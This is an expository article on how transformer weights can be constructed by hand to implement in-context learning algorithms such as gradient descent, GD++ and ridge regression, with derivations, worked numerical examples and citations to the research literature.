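# Explaining in-context learning by constructing transformer weights

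## What does it mean to explain in-context learning by constructing weights?

In-context learning is a machine-learning model's ability to improve its predictions using examples in its prompt (the text or data it receives as input) without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The best-known models that do this are large language models, most of which are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Some theorists explain this ability by choosing weights by hand that make a transformer carry out a known learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. These weights, together with a proof that they compute the algorithm, are called a construction.

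Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate in-context learning with three French words: *maison → house, chat → cat, chien →*. A language model continues the line with *dog*, although nobody has told it that the task is translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named this ability and measured it in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 used the same weights throughout and scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, where a prompt typically holds 10 to 100 examples.

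Ordinary machine learning stores what it extracts from data in the weights. Here the weights don't change, so whatever the model extracts from the examples must be in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, calls this a "central theoretical paradox" and lists the mechanism as an open question. However, GPT-3 was trained on plenty of French, so the two finished pairs may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use, rather than taught it a new one. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined their terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes an old one.

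### The transformer layer

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a data point in most theoretical work on in-context learning. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to move information between positions, then applies a feed-forward network to each position separately.

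Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$. An attention head multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i,\qquad k_i = W_K h_i,\qquad v_i = W_V h_i .$$

The score $s_{ij} = k_j^\top q_i$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query vector at position $i$. The head turns scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, adds up the values with those weights, and applies one more matrix $P$:

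$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + P\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The result is added to the old vector and does not replace it. This residual addition lets later layers reuse what earlier ones wrote. A layer with several heads gives each head its own matrices and adds all their outputs. The feed-forward part then computes

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which acts on each entry separately. In language models the sum over $j$ stops at position $i$, so that no token can read from later ones; many constructions drop that restriction. Practical models also normalize the vectors and scale the scores, which the simplest constructions leave out.

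Three versions of attention recur in the literature, and they differ only in how they turn scores into attention weights. In the table below, $T$ is the number of tokens, and the last column gives the weights for a sequence of two tokens with scores 2 and −1.

| Attention | $a_{ij}$ | Scores 2 and −1 become |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{s_{ij}} \big/ \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}$ | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Linear | $s_{ij}$ | 2 and −1 |
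| ReLU | $\max(0, s_{ij})/T$ | 1 and 0 |

Constructions use different kinds of attention, and a theorem about one kind does not automatically hold for another. In standard softmax attention, the weights are positive and sum to one, so a head can only average the values. Linear attention multiplies each value by its raw score, so it can subtract as well as add. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, adopt it as their only departure from standard attention because, without the exponentials, a layer's output is a sum of products that can be matched term by term with a textbook formula. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, use ReLU attention for technical convenience. They point out that its weights are never negative and typically have a moderate sum, much like softmax weights.

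### In-context regression

To separate learning from recognition, Garg and colleagues replaced words with numbers. For each prompt they drew a fresh vector $w$ of length $d$ at random, drew inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and computed the labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The model receives the $n$ pairs and one further input, the query $x_{\text{query}}$ (not to be confused with the query vectors inside attention), and must predict $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$. This is in-context regression. Its prompt is usually a matrix with one column per token:

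$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_n & x_{\text{query}}\\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_n & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero marks the place of the missing label, and the model's answer appears there after the last layer. Bai and colleagues add rows with a constant 1 and a marker that separates the examples from the query. Garg and colleagues instead gave inputs and labels separate tokens. This is closer to how text arrives, but it makes a construction harder because some layer must first bring each label together with its input.

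Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate $w$ from the pairs. All start from the squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_i - y_i\right)^2 .$$

Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Least squares takes the $w$ that minimizes $L$, which is $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$ when the inverse exists; when there are too few examples to determine $w$, the convention is to take the shortest vector that fits. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, which pulls the estimate toward zero:

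$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

Gradient descent avoids the inverse. It starts from some guess, often zero, and repeatedly moves it a small distance, set by the learning rate $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(Xw - y).$$

A one-dimensional case shows how far the answers can differ. With examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and query 3, least squares finds $w=2$ and predicts 6. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ finds $w=10/6$ and predicts 5. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta=0.2$ halves its distance to the least-squares weight at each step, so its first three steps give weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

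The main reason for working with such an artificial task is that the right answers are known. Zhao (2026) gives them in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Least squares recovers $w$ when the labels carry no noise and the examples determine $w$. Ridge regression gives the best possible prediction when both $w$ and the noise are Gaussian, provided that $\lambda$ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of the entries of $w$. The task is also less trivial than the word "linear" suggests, because the prediction is linear in the query but depends on the examples through a matrix inverse. A transformer with fixed weights has to reproduce that dependence for every prompt.

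Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters from scratch on such prompts, with $d=20$ and standard Gaussian inputs and weight vectors. They measured squared error divided by $d$, so always answering zero would give an error of about 1. With 20 examples, least squares determines $w$ exactly and has zero error. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. With fewer than 20 examples, its predictions varied with the query almost exactly as predictions from the shortest weight vector that fits the examples do.

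Memorization cannot account for these numbers. The model was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that picking the best of them for a new prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. When they trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, picking the best would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the model's error changed little. They also compared the transformer with a method that estimates $w$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples, which is a single gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$. This method did far worse than the transformer, so the trained model was not computing a single step of that kind.

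The same approach worked for other kinds of function, with a separate model trained for each. On linear functions with only three nonzero coefficients, the transformer beat least squares and came close to the Lasso, a regression method designed for sparse problems. On small neural networks, it matched networks of the same shape trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. It also learned unseen decision trees from 100 examples, a task on which the usual tree-fitting algorithms did much worse.

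All of this concerns the relation between prompt and answer. It shows that the trained network contains some effective procedure for regression, but doesn't identify that procedure.

### What a construction proves

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) turned from which functions a transformer can learn in context to how it might learn them. They constructed weights to show which algorithms a transformer's layers could run, before asking which algorithm a trained model uses.

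A very small construction illustrates the method. Take the prompt matrix above and one softmax head. Set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, so that every score is zero and every one of the $n+1$ tokens gets the weight $1/(n+1)$. Let $W_V$ keep a token's label and erase its input, let $P$ be the identity, and set the feed-forward weights to zero. The label slot of the query, which held 0, now holds

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

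This is ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ for a model that predicts the same constant everywhere. It is a poor learner because it ignores the inputs, but it adapts to its examples with fixed weights, and the proof takes one line. The constructions in the research literature have the same form but are designed to implement better algorithms.

One first fixes the weights and then varies the prompt. The weights may depend on the dimension $d$, and in some constructions on the number of examples, but never on the examples themselves. Bai and colleagues state their goal as a single fixed transformer that works for a large set of data distributions. A transformer with weights tailored to one particular $w$ would be an ordinary regression model.

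The proof gives an upper bound on the resources needed. The toy case shows that one layer, one head and vectors of length $d+1$ suffice for the shrunken average. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers, with vectors whose length grows in proportion to $d$, suffices for one gradient step on one example, and that stacking such blocks gives more steps. They write that the bounds cover what it takes to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. The bounds also don't rule out a smaller network that does the same job in another way. Ruling that out would take a lower bound, which needs a different kind of proof.

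These upper bounds are still useful because they are much stronger than the older universality theorems, which show that transformers can approximate very broad classes of functions, including learning algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues object that those theorems generally require extreme numerical precision, very deep networks or an external memory tape. A construction that needs only a few layers of ordinary width makes it at least plausible that a real model has the capacity to run the algorithm.

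### Fast weights

The idea that a network with fixed weights can build a second, temporary set of weights while it runs is older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced linear attention back to systems that Schmidhuber had described in the early 1990s, in which a slow network, trained by gradient descent, sets the fast weights of another. The link takes one rearrangement. Without the softmax, the output at position $i$ is

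$$\sum_{j\le i} v_j\,(k_j^\top q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i = F_i\, q_i, \qquad F_i = F_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top .$$

The matrix $F_i$ multiplies the query vector just as a weight matrix would, but it changes with every token, while the slow weights $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ stay fixed after training. This largely explains how linear attention can learn in context without changing its trained weights, because the fast weights $F_i$ are computed from the prompt.

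What remains is to say which learning rule the writing amounts to. Plain addition stores pairs of keys and values, and it stores them cleanly only while the keys are orthogonal. A memory whose keys have $m$ entries therefore holds at most $m$ associations before they start to interfere. Schlag and colleagues responded by changing the architecture. In its simplest form their replacement is

$$F_i = F_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - F_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^\top ,$$

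which first looks up the value currently stored under the key and then corrects it by a fraction $\beta_i$ of the discrepancy. This is the classical delta rule, and it is also a gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert F k_i - v_i\rVert^2$. Later constructions leave the architecture alone and look for slow weights under which the ordinary additive update already performs a learning step; von Oswald and colleagues built theirs, which needs only a single layer of linear attention, directly on this work.

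### Three claims and their evidence

The sentence "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can express three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that weights implementing gradient descent exist, the next is that models trained on the test task itself have such weights, and the strongest is that real language models have them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, drew the main distinction between the first claim and the third, and grouped models trained on the test task with hand-built ones.

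An expressibility claim is that some choice of weights makes a transformer carry out the algorithm. A proof establishes this for the kind of attention, prompt format and numerical precision it assumes, and no experiment on a trained model can overturn it. The two stronger claims depend on this one, because training cannot make a transformer run an algorithm that no transformer of its size can run.

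The task-training claim is that training on in-context regression, or a similar task, produces weights that carry out the algorithm. Proving that such weights exist doesn't establish this, because many other weights might fit the training data equally well. The most direct evidence is a theorem about which weights training produces, or a comparison of the trained weights with the constructed ones. Matching predictions are weaker evidence because different algorithms can give nearly the same answers. In the one-dimensional example above, ten gradient steps bring the estimate within 0.002 of least squares, so a model that agrees with one will agree with the other. Telling them apart requires examining the intermediate layers or testing prompts on which the algorithms disagree. For instance, inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others slow gradient descent down but don't affect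 least squares.

Theoretical work on this claim still concentrates on very small models. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) studies one layer of linear attention with a single head, using the same prompt matrix as above. The relevant part of the model's prediction is linear in the trained parameters, so Bai and Huang can solve the course of training exactly. They still describe it as unsolved how training leads a transformer to learn in context.

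The language-model claim is that models trained on ordinary text carry out the algorithm when they pick up a task from a prompt. Ordinary text does not consist of regression problems in a fixed format, so results from models trained on such problems do not automatically apply to language models. Shen and colleagues criticize earlier work for calling what both kinds of model do "in-context learning". They also say that full equivalence would require the model with the examples in its prompt to give the same output as the model whose weights the algorithm has updated on those examples, for every set of examples and every test input. A weaker claim, such as that a few heads run something like gradient descent on some tasks, could be true without meeting this standard, but it would still need evidence from inside text-trained models, on tasks that they cannot simply recognize. Other mechanisms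 could also explain in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their own findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", and they name as a different mechanism the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

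## How can an attention layer take a step of gradient descent?

A single head of linear attention can take a step of gradient descent without a feed-forward network. Von Oswald and colleagues give the weights in their Proposition 1, and theorists still build on the result. For example, *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to a simplified model of systems that fetch documents before they answer. The derivation of Proposition 1 rewrites a gradient step as a change to the labels, then finds attention weights that make this change.

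### Changing the labels instead of the weights

An attention layer updates tokens. In the prompt matrix above, each token holds an input and a label, with no room for the weight vector $w$ that gradient descent would normally update. The layer therefore has to take a gradient descent step by changing the data in the tokens.

Written as a sum over the examples, the gradient step changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - w^\top x_j\right)x_j .$$

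The quantity in brackets is the residual of example $j$, the part of its label that the current weights fail to predict. After the step, the error on example $i$ is

$$(w+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i \;=\; w^\top x_i - \left(y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i\right).$$

The left side has the new weights and the old label, and the right side has the old weights and a new label, but both give the same error. Since later gradient steps depend only on the inputs and the errors, each step can keep $w$ fixed and subtract $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label instead.

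The amount to subtract at any point $x$ is

$$\Delta w^\top x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - w^\top x_j\right)\left(x_j^\top x\right).$$

Each example contributes its residual, multiplied by the dot product of its input with $x$. Linear attention computes exactly the sum of these contributions if the key and query vectors are the inputs and the values are the residuals.

### The four matrices

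Let $w_0$ be the weights from which gradient descent starts. In the matrices below, the first block covers the $d$ entries of the input and the second covers the label:

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\,I .$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep the input and erase the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_j^\top x_i$. The bottom row of $W_V$ computes $w_0^\top x_j - y_j$, which is the residual with its sign reversed, and places it in the label slot. The top row is zero, so the layer leaves all inputs as they were. $P$ supplies the learning rate and the division by $n$. Together they turn the label slot of token $i$ into

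$$y_i + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w_0^\top x_j - y_j\right)\left(x_j^\top x_i\right) = y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i ,$$

as required. This holds exactly for every prompt with $n$ examples, whatever distribution the data come from.

The same matrices act on the query token. If its label slot starts at $-w_0^\top x_{\text{query}}$, it ends at $-(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is the negative of the updated model's prediction. Multiplying by $-1$ gives that prediction, and Von Oswald and colleagues note that the final projection matrix found in most transformers can do this.

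With $w_0 = 0$ the query's slot starts at 0, as it does in the usual prompt matrix. For other starting weights something has to write the initial prediction into that slot. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, place a linear embedding layer before the attention layers and prove that $L$ layers can then take $L$ gradient steps from any starting point. One embedding matrix that works is

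$$\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ -w_0^\top & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which subtracts the initial prediction from every label slot, including the query's. The attention layers can then use the weights for $w_0=0$. Li and colleagues interpret $w_0$ as what the model remembers from training, which the examples in the prompt then adjust. The rest of this section takes $w_0=0$ unless it says otherwise.

Although no token stores $w$, the change in $w$ does appear in the computation. Multiplying $P$ by the layer's fast-weight matrix, the sum of $v_j k_j^\top$ over the examples, gives

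$$P\sum_{j=1}^n v_jk_j^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ -\Delta w^\top & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is why the construction needs only one layer for all $n$ examples, whereas the construction by Akyürek and colleagues uses several layers for a single example. The one-layer construction relies on tokens that already pair each label with its input, and on attention weights that can be negative.

### Two examples and a query

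Take inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels $2$ and $-1$, and the query $(1,1)$. The weight vector that fits both examples is $(2,-1)$, so the correct answer is 1. The prompt matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\\ 2 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $\eta = 1$, so that $P$ multiplies everything by $\tfrac12$. In the first layer, the two examples have values $-2$ and $1$ in their label slots. The first example has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so its label becomes $2+\tfrac12(-2)=1$. Similarly, the second label becomes $-1+\tfrac12(1)=-0.5$. The query has a score of 1 with both examples, so its slot becomes $0+\tfrac12(-2+1)=-0.5$, and the prediction is 0.5.

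A second layer with the same weights starts from these new labels. Its values are $-1$ and $0.5$, and it moves the query's slot to $-0.5+\tfrac12(-1+0.5)=-0.75$, so the prediction is now 0.75. The table shows the label slots through three layers, next to the weights that ordinary gradient descent would reach.

| Layers | Slot of example 1 | Slot of example 2 | Slot of query | Prediction | Gradient-descent weights |
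|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | (1.5, −0.75) |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 | (1.75, −0.875) |

The slots of the two examples hold residuals. After two layers, for instance, the weights predict 1.5 for the first example, whose label is 2, so its slot holds 0.5. As the fit improves, the residuals shrink toward zero.

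This also explains the minus sign at readout. Every label slot holds its original content minus the current prediction. For an example, this is the label minus the prediction, but the query's slot starts at zero, so it holds the negative of the prediction. In a single layer, one could avoid the sign change by reversing $P$, because the examples' slots aren't used afterwards. With more layers, reversing $P$ fails because the next step needs correct residuals and the same matrices act on the examples and the query. A sign change is then necessary, though one could negate all the labels at the start instead of the answer at the end.

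The query token must not act as an example. In the first layer it contributes nothing to the attention sum, because its label slot holds 0 and so its value is zero. In the second layer the slot holds $-0.5$. If the sum included the query there, this number would act as the residual of a third example, and the prediction would be 0.25 instead of 0.75. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a mask in every layer that removes the query from the keys and values.

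The learning rate is part of the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. In this example, $\eta=2$ would give the exact answer after one layer. If another prompt had inputs twice as large, each layer with the same $\eta$ would triple the error and flip its sign. A fixed network can only use a learning rate that works well on the prompts it typically receives. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training can set this rate to minimize the average loss over tasks.

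### Many layers and a matrix for each

The example generalizes to a transformer with $L$ layers, which can take $L$ steps of gradient descent. If $w_\ell$ is the weight vector after $\ell$ steps and $w_0=0$, then before the first layer the slot of each example holds its label, which equals the residual $y_i - w_0^\top x_i$. Each layer uses the current residuals $y_i - w_\ell^\top x_i$ as its values and subtracts the effect of the next step, so the slots then hold $y_i - w_{\ell+1}^\top x_i$, ready for the next layer. The layers may share their weights, which amounts to running one layer in a loop, or each may have its own learning rate.

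A layer can do more than choose a learning rate. To see what else is possible, it helps to combine the four matrices into two. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, observe that a linear-attention head depends on its weights only through two products. Write them as

$$G = W_K^\top W_Q,\qquad U = P\,W_V .$$

The update is then

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j=1}^n \left(h_j^\top G\,h_i\right) U h_j ,$$

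so $G$ determines the scores and $U$ determines what the head writes. The construction above has the identity in the input block of $G$. Ahn and colleagues allow any $d\times d$ matrix there, and a different one in each layer:

$$G_\ell = -\begin{pmatrix} A_\ell & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad U_\ell = \frac1n\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their Lemma 1 says that the network then performs preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix multiplies the gradient before each step. The proof repeats the stacking argument. If the slots hold the residuals $r_i = y_i - w_\ell^\top x_i$, the layer changes them to

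$$r_i - \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n r_j\,x_j^\top A_\ell\,x_i = y_i - \Big(w_\ell + \frac1n A_\ell^\top\sum_{j=1}^n r_jx_j\Big)^{\!\top}x_i .$$

The sum $\frac1n\sum_j r_jx_j$ is minus the gradient of $L$ at $w_\ell$, so the bracket on the right contains the new weights

$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell^\top\,\nabla L(w_\ell).$$

The query's slot follows the same formula with 0 in place of $y_i$, so after $L$ layers it holds $-w_L^\top x_{\text{query}}$. Ahn and colleagues write the step with $A_\ell$, whereas this calculation gives $A_\ell^\top$. The two are equal when $A_\ell$ is symmetric, and otherwise one can match their step by putting the transpose into the weights. Choosing $A_\ell = \eta I$ gives plain gradient descent.

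Preconditioning helps when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. One of Ahn and colleagues' test problems has five-dimensional inputs with variance 1 in three directions, 0.25 in a fourth and 0.0625 in the fifth. With many examples and $\eta=1$, each step of plain gradient descent removes about 6% of the remaining error in the fifth direction, so it takes eleven steps to halve it. If $A_\ell$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the inputs, a single step removes nearly all the error in every direction.

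That matrix is still part of the fixed weights, so it can match the inputs that the network usually sees but can't adapt to the inputs in a particular prompt. When a prompt has few examples, its inputs may look quite different from the average, which makes the matrix wrong for that prompt.

### Transforming the inputs: GD++

The constructions so far leave the inputs unchanged. A layer can change them as well, and this gives it a preconditioner that depends on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues keep $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and alter the other two matrices:

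$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0\\ 0 & \eta/n\end{pmatrix}.$$

The values now contain the inputs too. The label slots change exactly as before, and at the same time every input, including the query's, becomes

$$x_i - \gamma\sum_{j=1}^n x_j\left(x_j^\top x_i\right) = \left(I - \gamma X^\top X\right)x_i .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues call the resulting algorithm GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step on the labels and transforms the inputs for the layers after it. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe GD++ with two numbers per layer, one for each operation.

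The benefit first appears in the second layer. Write $H = I-\gamma X^\top X$. The first layer has taken an ordinary gradient step to $w_1$, and the label slots hold $y_i - w_1^\top x_i$, where $x_i$ is still the original input. The scores in the second layer, however, come from the transformed inputs and equal $(Hx_j)^\top(Hx_i) = x_j^\top H^2x_i$. This is the score that Lemma 1 would produce with $A = \eta H^2$, apart from the factor $\eta$, which GD++ applies through $P$. In terms of the original inputs, the second layer therefore computes

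$$w_2 = w_1 - \eta\,H^2\,\nabla L(w_1).$$

The matrix $H^2$ acts as the preconditioner, and the network computes it from the examples in the prompt. The third layer receives inputs that two layers have transformed, so its preconditioner is different again. In the last layer the transformation has no effect, because no later layer uses the new inputs. GD++ with only one layer is therefore the same as one step of plain gradient descent.

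$H$ speeds up learning by reducing the condition number of $X^\top X$, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large, because a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much the inputs vary along one direction, and the transformation changes it to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma=0.05$, for example, a largest eigenvalue of 10 and a smallest of 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9, so the condition number falls from 10 to about 2.8.

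The transformation is useful only if $\gamma$ suits the data. In the same example, $\gamma=0.1$ would turn the eigenvalue 10 into 0 and erase that direction from the inputs, so later layers could get no more information about it. Von Oswald and colleagues calculated the condition numbers for 10,000 prompts of 25 examples each. The values moved close to 1 as $\gamma$ approached 0.099, but increased rapidly once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1. They explicitly presented their explanation of why GD++ is faster as heuristic. Vladymyrov and colleagues later proved that, with suitable settings, the number of layers GD++ needs to reach an error $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, plus a term that depends on the condition number. For plain gradient descent, the number grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

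A layer can also combine the two kinds of preconditioning. Ahn and colleagues study layers with a free matrix $A_\ell$ in the input block of $G$ and another free matrix $B_\ell$ in the input block of $U$. $A_\ell$ can adapt the steps to the usual distribution of inputs, and $B_\ell$ transforms the inputs of the current prompt. When both matrices are multiples of the identity, the algorithm is GD++ with separate step sizes for each layer.

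Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that in every linear-attention network of this kind, with any weights and any number of layers and heads, the query's label slot holds $-w_\ell^\top x_{\text{query}}$ for some vector $w_\ell$ that depends on the examples. The proof assumes that the query is masked out of the keys and values and that the prompt has the format used here. Because the architecture guarantees a linear model, finding one inside such a network is not evidence of gradient descent. That evidence has to come from how $w_\ell$ depends on the examples.

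### Different weights, same computation

The matrices above are one choice among infinitely many. Since only $G$ and $U$ matter, one can rotate the keys and query vectors together. For any rotation matrix $R$, replacing $W_Q$ by $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $RW_K$ gives

$$(RW_K)^\top(RW_Q) = W_K^\top R^\top R\,W_Q = W_K^\top W_Q ,$$

because $R^\top R=I$. The scores do not change, although the entries of both matrices may look entirely different. In the same way, one can replace $W_V$ by $RW_V$ and $P$ by $PR^\top$. The clean blocks of zeros and ones in the construction are thus a convenience for the reader, and a trained network has no need to reproduce them.

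In linear attention, $G$ and $U$ can also be rescaled without changing the output. Multiplying $G$ by any nonzero number $s$ multiplies every score by $s$, and dividing $U$ by $s$ cancels that factor. Von Oswald and colleagues note this ambiguity, and Ahn and colleagues state their optimal weights only up to such a rescaling. Softmax attention still allows the rotations but not this rescaling, because multiplying the scores by $s$ changes the relative sizes of the attention weights.

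If the network has an embedding layer and a readout layer, one can even rotate the coordinates of the tokens themselves. The embedding then produces $Rh_i$ instead of $h_i$, every layer uses

$$G' = RGR^\top,\qquad U' = RUR^\top ,$$

and the readout undoes the rotation. Substituting these into the update shows that each token is $R$ times what it was before, at every depth. All layers must use the same $R$, since the residual addition carries the coordinates from one layer to the next. After such a rotation no single entry of a token is the label slot. The residual is still there, but it may be spread over all $d+1$ entries, and anyone looking for it would have to find the right direction first.

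Reordering the learning rates can change the intermediate predictions, but Li and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the final weights as long as each rate is a single number. Each step multiplies the distance to a least-squares solution by a matrix $I - \frac{\eta_\ell}{n}X^\top X$, and the order doesn't matter because these matrices give the same product in any order. In the worked example, learning rates of 1 and then 0.5 give predictions of 0.5 and then 0.625, while the opposite order gives 0.25 and then 0.625. Ahn and colleagues find the same symmetry when every $A_\ell$ is a multiple of one matrix, the inverse covariance of the inputs. Their proof relies on this condition, and layers with unrelated matrices generally can't be reordered without changing the result.

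A direct comparison of a trained network with the construction therefore has to use the products $G$ and $U$ and correct for their scale. This is harder with several layers because, as von Oswald and colleagues found, changing the scale in one layer can affect the scales in others.

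## How can a transformer compute ridge regression or Newton's method?

The ridge regression formula $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$ contains a matrix inverse, and no part of a transformer inverts matrices directly. Gradient descent on the ridge loss avoids the inverse but can take many steps. A transformer can instead compute the inverse exactly by updating it one example at a time, or approximate it quickly by repeated matrix multiplication. With one input variable, the inverse is a single division.

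### Layers as instructions

Akyürek and colleagues build their transformers much as one writes a computer program. Each token's vector serves as memory, with some entries holding data and the rest free for intermediate results. Each layer carries out one of four instructions:

- *Move* copies entries from one token into a later one.
- *Multiply* reads two groups of entries within a token as matrices and stores their product.
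- *Divide* divides a group of entries by the absolute value of another entry.
- *Affine map* multiplies two groups of entries by fixed matrices, adds the results and a constant, and stores the sum.

They state in Lemma 1 that a single layer can carry out any of these. The layer is close to those in real language models. It has softmax attention that can't read later tokens, a feed-forward network with the smooth GeLU nonlinearity, and layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

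Attention moves data between tokens. Each token's vector includes a code for its position, and the transformer's weights are chosen so that comparing these codes gives the desired source token a very large score. Softmax then puts almost all the attention on that token.

Multiplication relies on the curvature of GeLU. Near zero, $\mathrm{GeLU}(x)\approx \frac{x}{2}+\frac{x^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$, and one can get a product from the squares:

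$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GeLU}(x)-\mathrm{GeLU}(y)\big].$$

For 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 0.0195 instead of the exact product, 0.02. The approximation improves as the numbers get smaller, so the layer shrinks them first and rescales the result. GeLU's curvature would cause errors in addition, so the layer first adds a large constant to move the numbers to where GeLU is almost a straight line, then subtracts the constant afterwards.

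Division relies on layer normalization. Suppose a vector has one entry $Nc$ and another close to $-Nc$, with $N$ very large, and all other entries are tiny. Its standard deviation is then almost exactly proportional to $|c|$, so normalizing the vector divides the tiny entries by $|c|$, up to a known factor.

### Two programs

Akyürek and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, so the program for a gradient step has to start by bringing them together. With starting weights $w$, learning rate $\alpha$ and one example $(x_1,y_1)$, it runs as follows:

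1. Move $x_1$ into the token that holds $y_1$.
2. Compute $w^\top x_1$ with an affine map.
3. Subtract $y_1$.
4. Multiply the result by $x_1$.
5. Write $w$ into free entries.
6. Add $\lambda w$, the contribution of the ridge penalty.
7. Subtract $2\alpha$ times the result from $w$, which gives the new weights $w'$.
8. Move $w'$ into the query's token.
9. Multiply $w'$ by $x_{\text{query}}$ to get the prediction.

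The number of instructions doesn't depend on $d$, and the longest things to store are vectors of length $d$. The program therefore needs a constant number of layers and a width of order $d$, which is the bound in Theorem 1 mentioned in the first section. Unlike the construction that changes the labels, this one stores the weight vector explicitly in a token. The theorem covers a single update on one example, and going through $n$ examples means repeating the program, so the number of layers grows in proportion to $n$.

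Theorem 2 concerns ridge regression. The matrix to invert is a sum with one term for each example:

$$X^\top X+\lambda I = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top .$$

Its starting point $\lambda I$ has the simple inverse $I/\lambda$. When a new example adds $xx^\top$ to a symmetric matrix $A$ whose inverse is already known, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

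The only division is by a single number, which is always greater than 1 here, so the divide instruction's use of absolute values isn't a problem.

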